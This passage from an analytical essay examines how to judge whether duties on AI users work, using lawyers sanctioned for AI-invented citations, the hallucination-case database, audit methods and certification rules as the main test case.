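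| Another tester repeats a random fifth of the tests | Invented or careless results | The repeats stop, or differ more and more from the original results |
| A limit on drafts per reviewer per hour, and no bonus for volume | Approval without reading | Long drafts take no longer to review than short ones; planted errors get through |
| Reviewers report to someone outside sales, and the deployer records why it moves one | The removal of strict staff | The reviewers who block most are the ones who move |
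| Employers declare every screening tool, including those they consider exempt, and give the reason | Silence that could mean exemption or violation | Few declarations, or hundreds that claim exemption in the same words |
| A contractual right to suspend the tool and to report its faults, with a fallback that staff have practised | Dependence on one supplier | The log shows serious faults, but nobody has ever switched the tool off |
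| The regulator publishes the reasons for large changes in its results, and another body re-inspects a sample | Capture of the regulator | Failure rates and penalties both fall, and nobody can explain why |

Limits on pace need particular care. If the law sets a minimum of three minutes per draft, a nurse can leave each one open for three minutes while she does something else. Planted errors are harder to get around, as long as the clinic does not choose them.

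An inspector can check whether unusually many clinics report scores just above the pass mark without visiting any of them. Suppose the law requires reviewers to catch at least 60 of 100 planted errors, and 50 clinics all have a true detection rate of 62 percent. Chance alone would put about 15 of them below 60 in any one year. If all 50 report a pass, some have probably repeated the test until they passed, or left errors that their reviewers missed out of the count. The inspector should start with the clinics that reported 60 or 61.

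## Judging whether a duty works: lawyers and invented citations

An inspector can spot clinics that inflate their test scores, but a legislature also needs to know whether a duty prevents harm. Most duties for users of AI are too new for anyone to tell. Lawyers are the fullest test so far, because they had to check what they filed long before AI existed. Zacharias (2004) pointed out in *Lawyers as Gatekeepers* that lawyers have always been gatekeepers, partly because they screen the legal arguments that reach a court.

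Invented cases are among the easiest errors to catch. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, the opposing lawyer gains by exposing a false one, and judges punish offenders in public. If lawyers still file invented cases, a similar duty will probably work less well in clinics, where errors are harder to see and patients cannot check them. If the duty does work for lawyers, that would be only weak evidence that it would work in clinics, because clinical errors are harder to catch.

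### Sanctions since 2023

In Mata v. Avianca, two New York lawyers representing a passenger in an injury claim against an airline filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When nobody could find the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and every judge named in the fake opinions. Charlotin's online database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that Castel punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for not correcting the mistake promptly.

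In June 2025 the English High Court decided Ayinde, which combined two matters. In the first, a homeless man's barrister cited five cases that did not exist, and an earlier judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre involved to pay 2,000 pounds each. In the second, a man suing a Qatari bank for 89 million pounds did legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor filed it without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 cases it cited did not exist. The court held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but referred the lawyers to their regulators instead. It added that guidance alone was not working and that managing partners and heads of chambers had to take practical steps.

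A month later, in Johnson v. Dunn, an Alabama federal judge ruled on invented citations in motions filed by Butler Snow, a firm of several hundred lawyers defending the state's former prisons chief. One partner had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. The judge thought fines and bad publicity were not deterring lawyers. She removed three of the firm's lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly, and ordered them to show the ruling to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases. She did not sanction the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the misuse.

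Larger firms have made the same mistake. K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers, filed a brief based on an outline that a lawyer at another firm had written with AI tools. Neither firm checked the citations. The retired judge supervising the dispute nearly relied on the invented cases in an order, and in May 2025 ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions invented material in filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026.

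Penalties grew in 2026. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that in March a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700, possibly a record. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) describes a costs order that an expert called the highest of its kind in Canada. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October a New York federal judge, who had already ended a case because of an attorney's false citations, ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

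The penalties are also uneven. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of erroneous citations. In *Noland*, a 2025 California case, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 but refused to make them pay the other side's fees. TrustCitation, a site about checking citations, notes that the opponents had not flagged the fabrications either. The ruling gives opposing lawyers a reason to act as a second gatekeeper.

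Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware ruling of November 2026. A lawyer learned that quotations in a brief did not exist and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, which were real. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. In both Leiske and Johnson, the firm escaped sanctions even though its precautions had failed. If courts accept policies and training as a defence, firms will adopt them. A court could instead ask whether the firm had ever checked a sample of its own briefs.

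### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 after finding little data on the problem. He finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag their details. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases in late November 2026, from dozens of countries. A case normally qualifies only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, though Charlotin includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

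The total was only 116 in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), but the number of new rulings may now be falling.

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 154 |
| April to June | 435 | 145 |
| July to September | 376 | 125 |
| October to late November | 117 | roughly 70 |

The last row will grow, because Charlotin finds many rulings late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database held only around 700 in January, according to freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing*. Late additions could erase much of the 86-case drop between the first and third quarters. In Britain, the numbers were still rising in the autumn. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases on 28 October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier.

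Most of these cases don't involve lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that people without a lawyer accounted for about 60 percent of the 1,058 American cases in the database in June. That leaves about 420 cases that involve lawyers and so test a professional duty, more than three times the 128 that Cronkite News (2025) reported in October 2025.

The library also points out that the public sees only the cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it. About 720 of the American cases came from federal courts and 340 from state courts. State trial courts handle nearly all of the country's lawsuits, so the database must miss a great many of their cases. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office, which would help with unreported cases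 but not with undetected ones.

A false citation does not prove that AI was involved, either. On 4 December 2026 Nebraska's Supreme Court referred a lawyer for possible discipline over two fictitious cases in a brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI for that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that a commercial tracker had nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident.

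### From a count to a rate

The number of exposed cases can rise while the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers file a million briefs a year. In the first year, they use AI for 10 percent of them, and 1 percent of those, or 1,000 briefs, contain an invented case. Courts expose one in ten of these, so the database gains 100 entries. Two years later, lawyers use AI for 40 percent of briefs, and only 0.4 percent of those, or 1,600 briefs, contain an invented case. Courts are now alert to the problem and expose one in four, so the database gains 400 entries. The annual count has quadrupled, although the error rate among AI-assisted briefs has fallen by 60 percent.

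However, the number of bad briefs has increased from 1,000 to 1,600. Each AI-assisted brief is less likely to be bad, but judges and opponents have more false citations to deal with. A drafter needs the rate to judge whether lawyers check their work and the number of bad briefs to judge how much harm remains.

To work out the rate from the database, one would calculate

C ÷ (N × a × s)

where C is the number of exposed briefs, N is the number of all briefs, a is the share written with AI, and s is the share of bad briefs that courts expose. Nobody knows s, and a is hard to measure. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier, but that does not reveal how many briefs they used it for.

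Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates that more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting, compared with almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. An error rate calculated from the number of AI-drafted filings could therefore be off by a factor of nearly ten. The Stanford team calibrated its detectors with filings from Charlotin's database, where invented cases had revealed the use of AI.

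*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson 2026) scored federal complaints by people without lawyers on three features of AI writing. It set the threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT and counted only the increase over that baseline. This put the share with AI writing at 13.9 percent among complaints not written on a court's standard form. Both studies examined complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, but invented cases tend to appear in the briefs that argue points of law. Nobody seems to have made the same estimate for lawyers' briefs.

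#### Auditing a sample

A random audit of briefs would avoid the unknown s, because the auditors would look up every citation whether or not a judge had complained. No such audit seems to exist. The closest model is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had already decided against people who never responded. In 4 percent of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. Those errors had nothing to do with AI, but the method transfers well to briefs because it starts from work that had already passed review.

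In the example's later year, 16 of every 10,000 briefs would contain a case that AI had invented, so an audit of 10,000 would find about 16, with a margin of error of about 8 either way. Software could do the first pass. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI checkers on excerpts from old appeal briefs with planted errors. The checkers found most citations to non-existent cases but were less reliable on subtler errors, such as a wrong page number. They also wrongly flagged some genuine cases that were missing from the free database they searched. A checker built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, flagged a quarter of these cases, and a weaker one flagged two-thirds. If a checker wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound briefs, people would have to check about 500 briefs to confirm the 16 bad ones.

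The audit would still not show whether a low error rate came from careful lawyers or accurate software. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent were false with the early models, 1.23 percent with the best 2024 model, and 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The documents averaged about 11 citations each. If the errors were spread evenly, roughly one in eight documents from the 2024 model would contain a false citation, and about half of those from GPT-5.1. A lawyer who checked equally well throughout would then have filed about four times as many briefs with false citations after switching from the 2024 model to GPT-5.1.

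To measure how much lawyers' review reduces errors, an evaluator needs the error rate before and after it. If 10 percent of drafts contain an invented case and 0.4 percent of filed briefs do, lawyers stop 96 percent of the bad drafts. Firms could supply the first figure by keeping the drafts. Without it, nobody can tell whether the decline in 2026 came from sanctions or, as Charlotin largely believes, from better models and tools.

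### Why lawyers still file invented cases

In 2023, ignorance of the risk was a good explanation for invented citations. Willison expected the publicity around Mata to put lawyers off, and Pfefferkorn found in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that many offenders had not understood that AI tools invent things. But ignorance is hard to credit when the lawyer chairs an AI subcommittee. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample of 114 American cases appeared more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days, although some of those filings may predate the first reprimand.

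Time pressure seems more plausible. Half of the firms in the sample were solo practices, and another 40 percent had 25 or fewer lawyers. This could reflect overwork, but small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they may simply file most of the briefs. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that checking AI's output can use up the hours it saved. But checking that a case exists takes little time, so a lack of time better explains why lawyers don't read the cases they cite than why they don't confirm that those cases exist.

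Small penalties make it worse. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, a lawyer's hour is worth 300 dollars, one in ten AI drafts contains a false case, and courts catch one in four. A lawyer who skips the check then has a 2.5 percent chance of a sanction. Confirming that all 20 cases exist takes half an hour and costs 150 dollars, so a sanction of more than

150 ÷ 0.025 = 6,000 dollars

makes it worthwhile. Reading all 20 takes five hours and costs 1,500 dollars, which requires a sanction of 60,000. The 5,000 dollars in Mata is close to the first figure, while only a penalty like the one in Oregon exceeds the second. The damage to a lawyer's reputation adds to the fine, but misdescriptions of real cases are also harder to catch than invented ones. If models improve until one draft in 100 is bad, both thresholds rise tenfold.

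Overreliance fits the recent cases best. Experiments on automation bias found that people accept wrong advice more readily when a source seems to support it, and legal research tools supply sources with every answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which such tools, some advertised by their vendors as free of hallucinations, gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. It also cites a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who drafted several filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A lawyer who trusts the tool sees no reason to spend half an hour checking its answers, whatever the fine.

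Warnings could address ignorance, faster checking could address lack of time, and higher fines or more detection could deter lawyers who gamble on not being caught. Planted errors may help with overreliance. But the database contains only lawyers who failed, so it cannot show whether careful lawyers were better informed, less busy or more afraid of punishment. To find out, a survey would have to ask both groups.

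### Rules that make lawyers certify

In 2023 a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Other judges followed with their own orders. Florida's Supreme Court went further in May 2026 by amending the state's court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. California's state bar and Texas have proposed similar wording. A signature on a federal filing already certifies reasonable inquiry, so a further certificate works mainly as a reminder. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign it and file false citations anyway.

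There seems to be no study of whether these rules reduce false citations. Comparing the number of sanctions before and after a rule would mislead, because a judge who introduces one probably also looks harder and catches more. An evaluator could audit briefs in Florida and in a neighbouring state without the rule. If briefs with false citations fell from 20 to 10 per 10,000 in Florida and from 20 to 14 in the neighbouring state, better software probably explains six of Florida's ten-point drop and the rule the other four. With 10,000 briefs audited per state and period, the margin of error on that difference would be 16 per 10,000, so detecting an effect of four would take about 160,000 briefs per state and period.

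Differences between courts and judges also allow closer comparisons. Denning notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that only one trial district in North Carolina has an order on AI. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so chance decides whether a lawyer's judge has a certification order. Lawyers who appear before both kinds of judge may keep checking out of habit when no order applies, which would make the order look less effective than it is.

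### Five measurements for any deployer duty

The same measurements would work for other deployers.

| Measurement | Lawyers' citations | The clinic's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | False citations in briefs from before ChatGPT | Errors in replies that nurses wrote themselves |
| Denominator | All AI-assisted briefs, including the clean ones | All AI-drafted replies that the clinic sent |
| Comparison group | Briefs before judges who have no certification order | Clinics that the duty does not yet cover |
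| Harm | Hours lost by courts and opponents; cases that clients lose | Injuries and delayed treatment |
| Useful outputs lost | Sound arguments and affordable help that people give up | Correct replies blocked and questions refused |

Error rates without AI are seldom zero. Liu and colleagues' checker found more than ten citation errors that people had left in briefs from before 2022, although invented citations were rare then. In a hospital, a comparison of AI and human errors may even favour the AI.

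Harm is the measure that evaluators are most likely to replace with counts of policies, certificates and training hours, which are easier to collect. The firm in Leiske would have scored well on all three. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a Texas judge on how few resources a busy court has for finding false citations. Courts could log the hours they spend looking for them. Orders to pay the other side's costs, such as the 39,000 dollars in New York, also show what a false brief costs an opponent. Clients may suffer more, since a court can dismiss a case over their lawyer's citations, as the New York judge in effect did.

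The last row matters most for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Liu and colleagues warn that these people may stop using AI if courts keep raising sanctions without giving them a reliable way to check citations. How much they would lose is uncertain. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1 percent of complaints with signs of AI drafting and 53.6 percent of the others. But the first group may include weaker cases from people who would not otherwise have sued, so the gap does not prove that AI harmed the people who used it.

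Even a rule that works can cost too much. Suppose a certificate prevents four bad briefs per 10,000, each of which would have cost courts and opponents $10,000, for a saving of $40,000. If each certificate takes a minute of a lawyer's time, at $5, the 10,000 certificates cost $50,000. If each bad brief cost $39,000 instead, the rule would save $156,000, more than three times its cost.

### Deloitte's refund

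In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cost about 440,000 Australian dollars. An academic noticed that it cited works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department maintained that the errors did not affect the report's recommendations.

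The refund shows that a client can make a consultant pay, but not whether consultants check their reports. An evaluator could establish a baseline by looking up the references in the department's older consulting reports. The denominator would be all the reports that consultants wrote with AI, which can be counted only if consultants disclose its use. The evaluator could also compare departments that require this disclosure with those that don't. Harm would mean a decision about welfare payments that relied on a false source, and lost outputs would mean useful reports that took longer or cost more.

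Consulting reports also have no opposing lawyer with a reason to look for mistakes. An outsider exposed the mistakes in Deloitte's report, and *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes another large firm's report full of hallucinations. The small number of known cases is therefore even weaker evidence of care than a small number of sanctions would be. A department could get better evidence by checking the references in a random tenth of the reports it commissions before paying the final instalment.
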